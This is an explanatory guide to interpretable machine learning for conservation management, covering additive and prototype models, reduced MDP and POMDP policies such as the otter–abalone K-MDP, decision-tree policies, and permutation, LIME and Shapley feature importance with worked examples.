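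Species distribution models seem to fit Rudin's argument well. Their inputs are tables of meaningful measurements, and their outcomes are noisy because a suitable site may be empty or surveyors may miss the animal. An additive model is therefore a plausible alternative to boosted trees or a neural network. Results from credit and health data don't show which model is best for a particular species, so an agency should compare the models on its own records. It should hold back whole regions for testing, because a random split puts neighbouring sites in both the training and test data, which favours a flexible model that has memorised local conditions.

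### Images and sound

Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise in those problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, whereas two similar patients may have different outcomes. A points score is also useless for a photograph or a bat recording, because a single pixel or sound sample means nothing to a reader.

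Rudin proposes building steps that people can follow into the network. A prototype network learns typical parts of its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It classifies a new photograph by scoring how closely parts of the photograph resemble those prototypes and adding up the scores. Rudin reports that these networks are harder to train but have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from.

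A concept bottleneck model uses named features instead. One part estimates whether each feature is present, and a simple second part predicts the answer from those features alone. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built one to distinguish two sparrow species by six features, including a striped chest and a white throat. If the model misses the stripes, a user can correct that feature and the prediction updates. The model was right on 81.4 per cent of test images, and in user tests it improved people's accuracy only under certain conditions. A similar model for bats might use the length, pitch and shape of a call.

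In both designs, the step from pixels to features is still a black box. A model may label a bird's chest as striped because of the grass behind the bird. Readers can follow how the features lead to the species, but they need other methods to check what in the image produced the features.

### Testing as a reason for trust

Some critics argue that high-stakes decisions don't require an interpretable model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology produces the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. On this view, evidence from a good trial justifies trust in a model better than an explanation does.

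The argument depends on the test resembling the model's eventual use. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine. Such a network can do well on images from the same hospitals and fail when the equipment changes. Camera-trap models that have learned backgrounds fail in the same way. An agency can find this out by testing them at new sites, but it has no similarly quick test for advice on baiting.

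Members of the public don't always put explanations first either. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury's 18 members heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days. For each of four uses, they chose among three hypothetical systems: one with full explanations but lower accuracy than human experts, one with partial explanations and accuracy equal to the experts', and one with no explanations but higher accuracy than the experts.

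| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors who favoured accuracy in medicine talked about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. In recruitment and criminal justice, they wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and humans to be able to find and correct bias. Van der Veer and colleagues note that the medical witnesses included a patient and a stroke charity worker, while the other witnesses were users of the systems, which may have influenced the votes. The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, so the juries don't show that this trade-off exists in practice.

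None of the four uses involved conservation, so an agency would need to ask people what they prefer. The jurors' reasons suggest that people might accept an opaque detector if it finds more seals than an interpretable one, but want an explanation for a restriction on their land because they might want to contest it.

### Reserve plans and wolf quotas

CAPTAIN is a planner that uses reinforcement learning, or trial and error in a simulation, to learn which areas to protect. Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Value*, tested several versions on marine data from New Zealand. Each had to choose 17,000 grid cells to protect for 583 species. With no protection, 60 species were critically endangered and 12 endangered at the end of the simulation. With three versions that chose 50 cells at a time, each trained by a different method, five or six species were critically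 endangered and none were endangered.

Although these results were nearly the same, one version's choice of cells differed by 48 per cent from the other two versions' choices. This resembles a Rashomon effect for plans. If a fisher asks why the plan closed one bay rather than another, the species data may give little reason for the choice. Among plans with similar results, the agency could pick one that is easier to explain or does less harm to fishers. Quintero Ossa and colleagues trained each version only once, and the species counts are simulated, so small differences between versions mean little.

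The experiment also shows how easily people can credit complexity with a gain that has a simpler cause, in this case choosing fewer cells at a time. The original training method left four species endangered when it chose 1,000 cells at a time, but none when Quintero Ossa and colleagues retrained it to choose 50. A newer method that also chose 50 at a time left none either. Its main advantage was that it trained in about 19 hours instead of 58.

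The main comparison doesn't include a readable rule. CAPTAIN's original design scores each cell separately and picks the highest, so a points score could replace the network. Testing this would show how many species are lost under the simpler rule. Another option is to reduce the policy to a few states that fit on a page.

Gimenez, Keller and Milleret (2026), in *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty*, take a different approach, in which beliefs about the animals and judgements about what matters are separate and open to inspection. One of their examples is how many wolves France should allow people to shoot. The beliefs come from a population model that they fitted to annual wolf estimates and past removals. The judgements are in a formula that scores each possible quota:

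score = (benefit − cost) × wolves removed − α × probability that the population falls below a minimum

The example sets the benefit of removing a wolf at 0.4, the cost at 0.15, the minimum population at 900 and α at 100. Each extra wolf removed therefore adds 0.25 to the score, and each extra percentage point of risk subtracts 1, so removing four more wolves offsets one more percentage point of risk. A farmer and a wolf charity can both see that trade-off, replace it with their own and see how the recommended quota changes.

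Nobody could do the wolf calculation by hand, since it simulates 500 possible outcomes for each of many plausible versions of the population. It therefore isn't simulatable in Lipton's sense, but people can discuss what each part means. A second example allocates trapping effort against invasive muskrats in the Netherlands, and treats one unit of effort as being as bad as 50 surviving muskrats. Gimenez and colleagues chose all these values for illustration, without involving decision-makers, so the results are not advice about wolves or muskrats. An agency using a black box could still separate predictions from values in the same way, by using the black box for the predictions and a published formula for the values.

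### What to try first

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring what each increase in complexity gains. For a recommendation based on tabular data, an agency could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the measure of success and set aside test sites or years before training anything.
2. Try a short tree and a points score, then an additive model, then an additive model with a few pairs.
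3. Train a strong black box on the same data as a benchmark.
4. Show the readable models to people who know the reserve, correct the data and train all the models again.
5. Compare the final models on the test data that the agency set aside.

The fourth step can matter more than the choice of algorithm. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures under New York's streets, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed faults in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these problems improved accuracy significantly. Rudin also proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An agency can make this reporting a contract requirement without waiting for a law.

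An agency can use an interpretable model without making it public, by letting only rangers and auditors read it. Secrecy helps when a model predicts where poachers will set snares, because a poacher who has read it can set them elsewhere. Rudin doubts that secrecy is needed to stop people gaming a model, because a well-designed score improves only when the thing it measures improves, but that argument doesn't apply to predicting snares.

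For images and sound, a neural network is usually the sensible starting point. The agency can still use interpretable models for the later steps, such as turning detections into population estimates and estimates into advice.

The gap in accuracy that justifies a black box depends on the decision, and an agency can work out what a gap means for its own. Suppose that a readable model gives wrong advice at 20 of 200 test sites and a black box at 14. If all mistakes are equally serious, the two models perform equally well in use when people catch six more mistakes with the readable model than with the black box. This assumes that they don't also overrule good advice, which only a test with users can establish. If one missed population matters more than many wasted surveys, the agency should give missed populations more weight in the comparison.

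The gap may also be due to chance. Suppose that only the black box was right at ten of the sites and only the readable model was right at four. Two equally accurate models would split those 14 sites at least that unevenly about 18 per cent of the time, so the agency should test more sites before paying for the black box.

A confirmed gap of that size could justify using a black box to sort camera-trap images, because an ecologist can check any doubtful picture the same day. An agency should require a larger gap before relying on a black box's advice to stop surveying for a species, because a mistake is likely to go unnoticed. That gap should be confirmed in regions and years the model has not seen.

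## Making a management policy small enough to read

A policy can be hard to understand even when it isn't secret and contains no neural network. Many conservation policies are tables that list the best action for every situation in a model. Anyone can look up one row, but few people can describe the overall pattern in 800 rows. Researchers have tried to shorten these tables while keeping most of their benefit, so that managers get the kind of readable model Rudin recommends.

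### A reserve with two states

A Markov decision process (MDP) lists the situations a manager may face, called states, and the actions available in each. For every state and action, it gives a reward and the probability of each possible state the following year. A discount factor, written γ, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the marsupials in the hypothetical reserve are either few or many, and each year the manager either baits foxes or waits. A year that begins with many marsupials earns ten points, and baiting subtracts four. With γ at 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 of a point now.

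| Marsupials now | Action | Reward this year | Chance of many next year | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Bait | −4 | 80% | 60.8 |
| Few | Wait | 0 | 20% | 57.2 |
| Many | Bait | 6 | 90% | 72.1 |
| Many | Wait | 10 | 80% | 74.8 |

The last column shows the total the manager can expect from taking that action now and the best actions afterwards:

value = reward this year + γ × expected value next year

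For baiting when marsupials are few, this is −4 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 74.8 + 0.2 × 60.8) = 60.8. Each value depends on the others, so a computer starts from a guess and recalculates until the values stop changing. The optimal policy, written π*, takes the action with the highest value in each state, and V* is that highest value. In this reserve, the optimal policy is to bait when marsupials are few and wait when they are many.

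A manager who wanted an even simpler rule could decide never to bait. The value loss, meaning the difference from the optimal policy, is 21.7 points if the reserve starts with few marsupials and 13.9 if it starts with many. The percentage loss also depends on the denominator, since 21.7 points is 36 per cent of 60.8 but 29 per cent of 74.8.

The model leaves out the survey that competes with baiting for the manager's budget. An MDP assumes that the manager always knows the current state, so paying for a survey would never be worthwhile. Models with hidden states, described below, drop that assumption.

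### Sea otters and northern abalone

Real models have more states because each new variable multiplies the number of states. Ten levels each for marsupials, foxes and years since fire would give 1,000 states.

The standard example in this research concerns sea otters and northern abalone, a shellfish, which are both endangered in British Columbia. Abalone are the otters' preferred prey, so, as *Managing Interacting Species* points out, recovery goals for the two can conflict. Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues (2020), in *Solving K-MDPs*, used an existing model that aims to maximise the abundance of both species over time. Its 819 states combine otter numbers with abalone density. Managers choose among four actions:

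- introduce otters;
- act against poaching, which halves the illegal abalone harvest;
- control otters, by removing those above 60 per cent of the number the habitat can support;
- do half of each of the last two, at half the effectiveness.

The optimal policy does at least as well as any other in every state of the model. A manager who knows both populations can find the row for that year and read off the action. But the manager can't easily see at what number of otters the advice changes, or whether a row contradicts what ecologists know. In slides for the paper, Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues titled a graph of all 819 states "A non-interpretable policy". They took up the problem because experts they worked with were puzzled by such policies.

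### Grouping the states

Their solution is a K-MDP, a smaller MDP with at most K states, each of which stands for a group of original states. They tested several ways of forming the groups. The one that performed best works as follows:

1. Solve the full model to find the best action π*(s) and the value V*(s) for every state s.
2. Choose K, and a width d for sorting the values into bins.
3. Label each state φ(s) = (π*(s), ⌈V*(s)/d⌉), where the half-brackets mean rounding up. States with the same label form a group.
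4. Build a smaller MDP from the groups, averaging the rewards and transition probabilities of each group's members.
5. Solve the smaller MDP and give every original state its group's action.
6. Work out how much value this policy loses in each original state of the full model, and report the largest loss.

A computer repeats the third step with different widths to find the smallest width d that gives no more than K groups. Narrow bins are better because they group only similar values. If K is smaller than the number of different actions in the optimal policy, no width will work. This happened with a model of invasive mosquitoes on three Torres Strait islands. The model has 6,097 states and 17 actions. The method divided the states into 102 groups with a loss of 0.7 per cent, but it couldn't divide them into only ten.

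All states in a group share a best action, so a manager who took that action would do as well as under the full policy. The loss arises in the fifth step, because the averaged model can favour a different action. Averaging treats every state in a group as equally likely, whereas a real population may spend most of its time in a few of them. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the smaller model an approximation.

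So at most four groups, one per action, are needed to reproduce the otter–abalone policy exactly. A list of four groups is useful to a manager only if each has a short description, such as "fewer than 200 otters". If a group is a scattered set of 300 combinations of otters and abalone, the manager still needs the original table to find out which group applies. The number of groups is therefore a poor measure of how readable a policy is.

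The theoretical limit on the loss is 2dR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward. In the otter–abalone model, γ is 0.96, which makes the limit 1,250dR. But no policy in that model can be worth more than R/(1 − γ), or 25R, so the limit is uninformative unless d is below 0.02. Researchers have to calculate the actual loss for each reduced policy.

### How much value the smaller policies lose

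Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues cut the otter–abalone model from 819 states to ten, with a loss of less than 2.8 per cent. From the model's starting point, with no otters and few abalone, two of the ten can never occur, so a manager could leave them out of the diagram. The same team's 2024 preprint, *Interpretable Solutions for Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, reports five states and a loss of 1 per cent.

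These figures appear to use the same measure. The 2020 paper defines the loss as the largest over all original states. *Solving constrained K-Markov decision processes* (Ferrer-Mestres and Chades, 2021) uses the same definition and had already reported five states with a 1 per cent loss. The definition gives a difference in value rather than a percentage, so the percentages are comparable only if they have the same denominator. A 1 per cent loss of value doesn't mean 1 per cent fewer animals, since value is the sum of discounted rewards over many years.

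The largest loss is a strict measure, and a sensible one for endangered species, because an average over states could hide a serious mistake in a rare state, such as a population close to extinction.

It is odd that five groups should lose less than ten, because ten allow finer distinctions. One possible cause is the search for d.

### A search that skips good groupings

The search assumes that if one width gives too many groups, every smaller width will too. Yang, Cho and Chades (2026) show in *Windowed A-K-MDP* that this is false. Suppose that K = 2 and that three states share a best action and have values V* = (3, 5, 8).

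| d | Bin for 3 | Bin for 5 | Bin for 8 | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Three, too many |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | {3, 5} and {8} |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Three, too many |
| 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Three, too many |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | {3} and {5, 8} |

The original method uses binary search, which halves the range of possible widths at each step. It starts with the range from 0 to 8 and tries 4, which works, so it looks for a smaller width. It tries 2, which gives three groups, and discards everything below 2. It then tries 3, which also gives three groups, and discards everything below 3, including the widths from 2.5 up to 3 that would have worked. The search closes in on 4 and returns {3} and {5, 8}. Either this grouping or the one from the discarded widths could lose less, depending on the rest of the model, so a good search should try both.

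Windowed A-K-MDP does this by calculating where the groups can change. A state's bin changes only when the width d passes V*(s) divided by a whole number. For the value 5, those points are 5, 2.5, 1.67 and so on. The program searches a window from the width that binary search found divided by 2.5 to that width multiplied by 2.5, and tries one width between each pair of neighbouring change points. For each different grouping with at most K groups, it builds and solves the smaller MDP, stopping early if the loss is zero. In the example, the window runs from 1.6 to 8, with the upper end capped at the largest value because no width needs to exceed it. The window contains seven change points, and the program finds the grouping that binary search missed.

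Yang and colleagues compared the two searches on 33 combinations of a model and a value of K, drawn from ten models, seven of them ecological. The new search had a lower loss in 25 cases and tied in eight. It could not have done worse, because the grouping from binary search is always one of its candidates. The 33 cases are also not independent, since many use the same model with a different K. The size of the improvements is more informative:

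| Model | Original states | K | Largest loss, binary search | Largest loss, Windowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gouldian finch | 162 | 8 | 30.0 | 9.3 |
| Gouldian finch | 162 | 13 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Otters and abalone | 819 | 50 | 0.144 | 0.023 |
| Fire management for a threatened species | 91 | 4 | 0.823 | 0 |
| Reserve selection | 2,187 | 30 | 0.148 | 0 |
| Invasive mosquito | 6,097 | 61 | 0.198 | 0 |

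Each model has its own units, so losses are comparable only within a row. For otters and abalone, the loss falls from about 1.4 to 0.2 per cent of the highest value of any state. Finding this improvement took 10,569 smaller MDPs, which is feasible for a model of this size.

A search of the otter–abalone model that combined the results for every K from 4 to 50 found a six-group policy that gives the same action as the original policy in all 819 states. Separate searches for each K had found zero loss for every K from 6 to 13 but not for 14. An agency that asks a supplier for a policy with at most 14 groups should therefore also ask for the results with fewer groups.

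Six groups with no loss of value are better on that measure than five that lose 1 per cent or ten that lose 2.8 per cent. But the copy of the model that Yang and colleagues downloaded lacked the state-coordinates file, which links each state to a number of otters and a density of abalone. Without that file, the six groups are just sets of state numbers, which a manager couldn't use.

### Groups that people can describe

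Ferrer-Mestres and Chades started from the concern that groups chosen by an algorithm may mean nothing to experts. Their version lets a user specify which states belong together, and then calculates the best action for each group and the resulting loss. For otters and abalone, they tried three sets of groups:

| Groups set by the user | Resulting policy | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 otters; 200 or more | Introduce otters; act against poaching | 9.46% |
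| Fewer than 200 otters; 200 to 3,500; more than 3,500 | Introduce otters; act against poaching; half control and half anti-poaching | 1.65% |
| Three ranges of otter numbers where abalone are scarce, with two more groups left to the algorithm | Five groups using three different actions | 25% |

The second policy is the most useful result in this line of work. A manager can remember it, and it doesn't require anyone to measure abalone. An abalone biologist can see at once that it recommends introducing a predator however scarce the abalone are, and can ask why. The policy loses at most 1.65 per cent of value, while the six groups of state numbers lose none, but most agencies would still be better off with it. The model's predictions about otters and abalone may well be wrong by more than 1.65 per cent. The value loss doesn't measure that error, because it compares two policies within the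 same model.

Plausible groups can still cause large losses. The third policy accounts for both species and has more groups, yet it loses 25 per cent. In a 2,000-state model of wolf culling, nine groups chosen by the algorithm lost nothing, but three chosen by the user lost 20 per cent, four lost 33.4 per cent and five lost 15.7 per cent. The version with four groups had to use one culling rate for every population from 500 to 999, while the version with three could change the rate at 800. Managers who propose round numbers as boundaries should ask for the loss to be recalculated with the boundaries moved a little.

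### When part of the state is hidden

Managers rarely know the state exactly. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), they have a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and they revise it after each observation. A survey can be worth its cost because its result may change the best action. In a mixed-observability MDP (MOMDP), managers can observe some parts of the state but not others. Conservation planners often use one in which managers can observe the population but don't know which of several experts has correctly predicted how it will respond to management.

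These policies are harder to read because they have to cover every possible belief. Programs usually store them as α-vectors. Each α-vector belongs to an action and lists the value of starting with that action under each hypothesis. Suppose that starting with fire management is worth 90 points if expert A is right and 40 if expert B is, while starting with cat control is worth 60 and 80. A manager who thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right expects 65 points from fire management and 70 from cat control, so cat control is better. If the probability that A is right exceeds about 57 per cent, fire management is better. A full policy can contain thousands of such vectors.

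*K-N-MOMDPs* (Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues, 2021) limits the visible states to K and the α-vectors to N. The team applied the limit on vectors to the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. The model has two visible states, a low or high probability that the population will persist, and includes the views of four experts who disagree about how the population will respond. Managers can do nothing, improve fire and grazing management, control feral cats or provide nest boxes. The team cut the policy from 11,644 vectors to six and kept at least 98 per cent of its value.

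The six-vector policy fits in a diagram with six nodes, and most of it fits in a paragraph. If the probability of persistence is low and all four experts are equally credible, managers start with fire and grazing management. If the probability becomes high, they continue until it drops, and then provide nest boxes. If fire and grazing management doesn't help, they control feral cats, and if that doesn't help, they return to fire and grazing management. Earlier researchers had reached similar advice by simulating particular scenarios, but they couldn't draw the whole policy.

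The second case concerns releases of modified mosquitoes to prevent dengue epidemics. The model has 100 levels of mosquito abundance, four possible values for an unknown feature of the population's growth, and four release rates from zero to 20 million insects a day. With K and N both set to eight, the smaller policy kept at least 91 per cent of the value. Some of its states could not be reached from the starting point, so the final diagram needed only four nodes.

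These percentages reflect a less strict test than those for otters and abalone. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues define the problem in terms of the largest loss, but the values they report for both cases are for the starting belief, in which every hypothesis is equally likely. A manager who is already fairly sure that one expert is right might lose more. The four-node dengue diagram is also complete only for an agency that starts with the same belief as the model.

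The method also needs at least one vector for each visible state, so a larger finch model with four species and 81 visible states still needed 81 vectors, down from 3,861. The Windowed results for the finch don't show how well this problem can be simplified, because Yang and colleagues used a version that treats the hidden part of the state as known.

### Decision-tree policies

A decision tree avoids groups that nobody can describe, because the path to each group describes it with a list of conditions, such as "more than 3,500 otters". The three-part otter policy above is a tree with two questions.

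*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) uses a robot in a slippery maze to show how using a smaller tree can reduce performance. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, but the smallest tree that represents it has up to four questions in a row. The best policy that needs no more than two questions in a row takes 13.3 steps on average, about 4 per cent more. It steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped part of the maze, and makes poor moves if the robot slips into it.

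That two-question tree is not a pruned copy of the best policy. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) explain in *SPOT* that a small tree made by imitating a policy can do badly because it may use its few questions on states that hardly affect the result. Searching directly for the best tree of a given size is better. For one model with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues cut an imitation program's tree from 236 questions to 22 while losing less than 1 per cent of the best possible performance.

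The direct search is difficult because the number of possible trees grows very quickly with their depth. Xiong and colleagues gave their program and an older one an hour on each of nine models with up to 7,958 states. Starting from scratch, the new program did better on five and worse on four. In one success, it found eight rules that cover all 625 states of a game in which a tiger chases an antelope around a small grid. Other test models represented computer networks, and none involved conservation.

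The otter–abalone model is small by these standards, so an agency could compute the best tree with two or three questions and compare it with a K-MDP. It would first need to recalculate the loss, because tree programs usually maximise the expected result from a given starting point, which can hide a large loss in a rare state. An agency should also check what happens when a tree recommends an unavailable action. The trees from Andriushchenko and colleagues can do this in some states, and the policy then picks an available action at random. This keeps the tree small, but a manager would want a definite alternative.

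A small tree, like a points score, is unreadable if its inputs have no clear meaning. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted trees to policies for video games, using 16 numbers that a neural network had extracted from the screen. A reader can follow a condition such as "feature 7 is below 0.3" without learning anything about the game.

### Whether managers can read the result

Reducing the number of states helps least when a model has many variables. With two variables, such as otters and abalone, a manager can see the groups as regions on a chart. *Interpretable Solutions for Stochastic Dynamic Programming* also applies its method to a seven-dimensional reserve-selection problem, where it greatly reduced the number of states but the solutions remained hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues used a version with 2,187 states, which matches seven sites with three possible conditions each.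 Their 30 groups therefore average about 73 states each. The policy loses no value, but nobody can chart it in seven dimensions, and a planner who asks why one site comes before another may find no short answer.

Yang and colleagues say that neither a small K nor a low value loss establishes that people can interpret a policy, that it is ecologically valid or that it is easy to carry out. No published study appears to have tested whether conservation managers understand these smaller policies better than the originals, or make better decisions with them. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues described testing with experts and behavioural scientists as immediate future work in 2020, and listed it as future work again in 2021. Their claim that managers can easily interpret diagrams with four to six nodes is plausible, but they base it on the size of the diagrams.

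Research on tree policies has a similar gap. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) found that removing branches could simplify a policy without an immediate loss of reward, but it measured interpretability only by proxies such as the number of leaves, and called for controlled studies with users. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposed measuring a policy's running time and memory use instead of asking people. Those measures are easy to collect and repeat, but a computer can run the 819-row otter table almost instantly, so a short running time doesn't show that a person can read the policy.

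The closest evidence from people comes from a study of a simulated self-driving car. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, showed 231 participants the same driving policy as a decision tree, a program or one of two text versions. Participants predicted the car's next few actions before and after seeing the explanation, and rated how usable it was. They predicted the car's behaviour better with the tree but rated text as more usable. Results also varied with participants' computer science experience and whether they had first watched the car crash.

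More people are familiar with driving than with managing abalone, and the participants weren't responsible for the car. Still, the result suggests that asking managers which format they like is a poor way to choose one. An agency could instead show them a few combinations of otters and abalone, ask what the policy recommends for each, and count the correct answers.

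## Explaining a recommendation by feature importance

When a model is too complex to read, an agency needs a post hoc explanation of its advice. One of the most common kinds is feature importance, a number for each input that measures how much it contributed to a prediction or to the model's accuracy. The main methods answer different questions:

| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy would the model lose, across many sites, without the information in this input? |
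| LIME | Which simple weighted sum best imitates the model near this site? |
| Shapley values | How much of the difference between this site's prediction and a reference prediction should we credit to each input? |

An invented model of nest failure in a ground-nesting bird is small enough to check by hand. It predicts the probability that a nest fails by adding up:

- 0.20 at every site
- 0.20 if foxes are present
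- 0.10 if the season is dry
- a further 0.20 if foxes and sparse cover occur together

The system advises baiting wherever the prediction is above 0.55. The prediction for a site with foxes, a dry season and sparse cover is 0.70, so it advises baiting there.

### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but it works with any model:

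1. Measure the trained model's average error on a set of records.
2. Shuffle one input, such as fox presence, among the records and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered records and measure the error again.
4. Subtract the original error from the new one.

If the average error rises from 0.12 to 0.18, the importance of fox presence is the difference, 0.06. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, instead divide the second error by the first, which gives 1.5. On their scale, 1 means the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the input.

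The importance score has no sign, so an ecologist can't tell from it whether the model treats foxes as good or bad for nests. It also describes a whole set of records rather than one site. If every site in the records has foxes, shuffling the fox column changes nothing, so its importance is zero. Yet the model would predict 0.30 instead of 0.70 for the dry, sparse site if foxes were absent.

An input's importance may differ between equally accurate models. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculate its highest and lowest importance among all models of a chosen type that predict nearly as well as a benchmark. Applying this method to COMPAS recidivism scores, they concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. If the range for fox presence ran from 1.0 (no reliance) to 1.8, an agency would know that some good models of nest failure rely on fox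 records and others do not.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, deals with one prediction at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that needs only the ability to run the model:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for instance by switching some of its features off.
2. Run the black box on each copy.
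3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
4. Fit a short weighted sum to the black box's outputs, and report its coefficients.

In the last step, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, π is the set of weights, L is the weighted squared difference between the two models' outputs, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

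The user chooses how quickly the weights shrink, and that choice affects the answer. In the nest model, foxes, drought and sparse cover can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. If all eight count equally, the best-fitting sum gives foxes a coefficient of 0.30 and sparse cover 0.10. As the weights concentrate on the combinations closest to the actual site, those coefficients rise towards 0.40 and 0.20. With more inputs, LIME can try only a random sample of combinations, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this makes the explanation uncertain.

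LIME can still expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal the problem because the test posts had the same pattern.

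LIME's weighted sum may fit poorly if the black box behaves in a complicated way even near the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user, so an agency that buys LIME explanations should ask for that measurement with each one.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost or payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted them to explain predictions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, calling the method SHAP. The easiest version to follow starts with a reference site, changes its inputs one at a time to those of the actual site, and records how much each change moves the prediction. An input's effect can depend on the order of the changes, so we average it over every order.

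Take a reference site with no foxes, a wet season and dense cover, where the prediction is 0.20. There are six possible orders:

| Order of changes | Foxes | Drought | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes, drought, cover | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Foxes, cover, drought | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Drought, foxes, cover | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Drought, cover, foxes | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cover, foxes, drought | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
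| Cover, drought, foxes | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.30** | **0.10** | **0.10** |

The three values add up to 0.50, which is exactly the difference between 0.70 and 0.20. The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The prediction once the inputs in S have their actual values is v(S), and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For foxes, the possible groups are nothing, drought, cover, and drought with cover:

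φ(foxes) = ⅓ × 0.20 + ⅙ × 0.20 + ⅙ × 0.40 + ⅓ × 0.40 = 0.30

Lundberg and Lee show that, once we have decided what counts as a missing input, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The starting value and the inputs' values must add up to the prediction. A missing input must get a value of zero. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's value must not fall.

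Even under these conditions, the Shapley values don't show what would change the advice, because their calculation doesn't use the 0.55 threshold for advising baiting. Drought and cover have the same value, but the prediction would be 0.60 in a wet season and 0.50 with dense cover, so only the change in cover would stop the system from advising baiting. The values also don't show that cover matters only where there are foxes, because they split the extra 0.20 equally between cover and foxes.

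Calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. 61 inputs form more than two quintillion groups, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights and no penalty for complexity.

### The reference site

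A manager whose whole district has foxes may want to compare the site with a more typical one, where foxes are present but the season is wet and the cover is dense. The prediction for that site is 0.40. Because foxes are now present from the start, making the cover sparse adds 0.20 in every order, so the Shapley value for cover doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. The value for foxes falls from 0.30 to zero because both sites have foxes.

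Both sets of values are correct. The original set explains why this nest is at greater risk than one at a safe site, and the new set explains why it is at greater risk than its neighbours. If a report lists "foxes: 0.30" without naming the reference, readers cannot tell which difference the value explains.

Software often uses many references instead of one. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that, when the software varies inputs independently, the resulting Shapley values are the averages of those calculated for each reference. The explanation then depends on which sites serve as references, so a supplier who uses sites from a whole country can explain the same prediction differently from one who uses sites from a single reserve.

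### Correlated predictors

Temperature usually falls as elevation rises. Shuffling elevation on its own can pair a summit's elevation with a valley's temperature, and the model must then predict for a site unlike any in its training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces records of pregnant men.

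One test used simulated data with ten inputs of known influence. When two inputs were strongly correlated, random forests and neural networks ranked them above three others with the same influence, and often above one whose influence was 20 per cent larger. A plain linear model ranked the inputs correctly.

Adding terms for pairs of inputs can remove that protection. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear model with such terms to house values that averaged about 22.5. For a house with a predicted value of 6.0, property tax had a SHAP value of 448. The calculation included altered versions of the house with predicted values as low as −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

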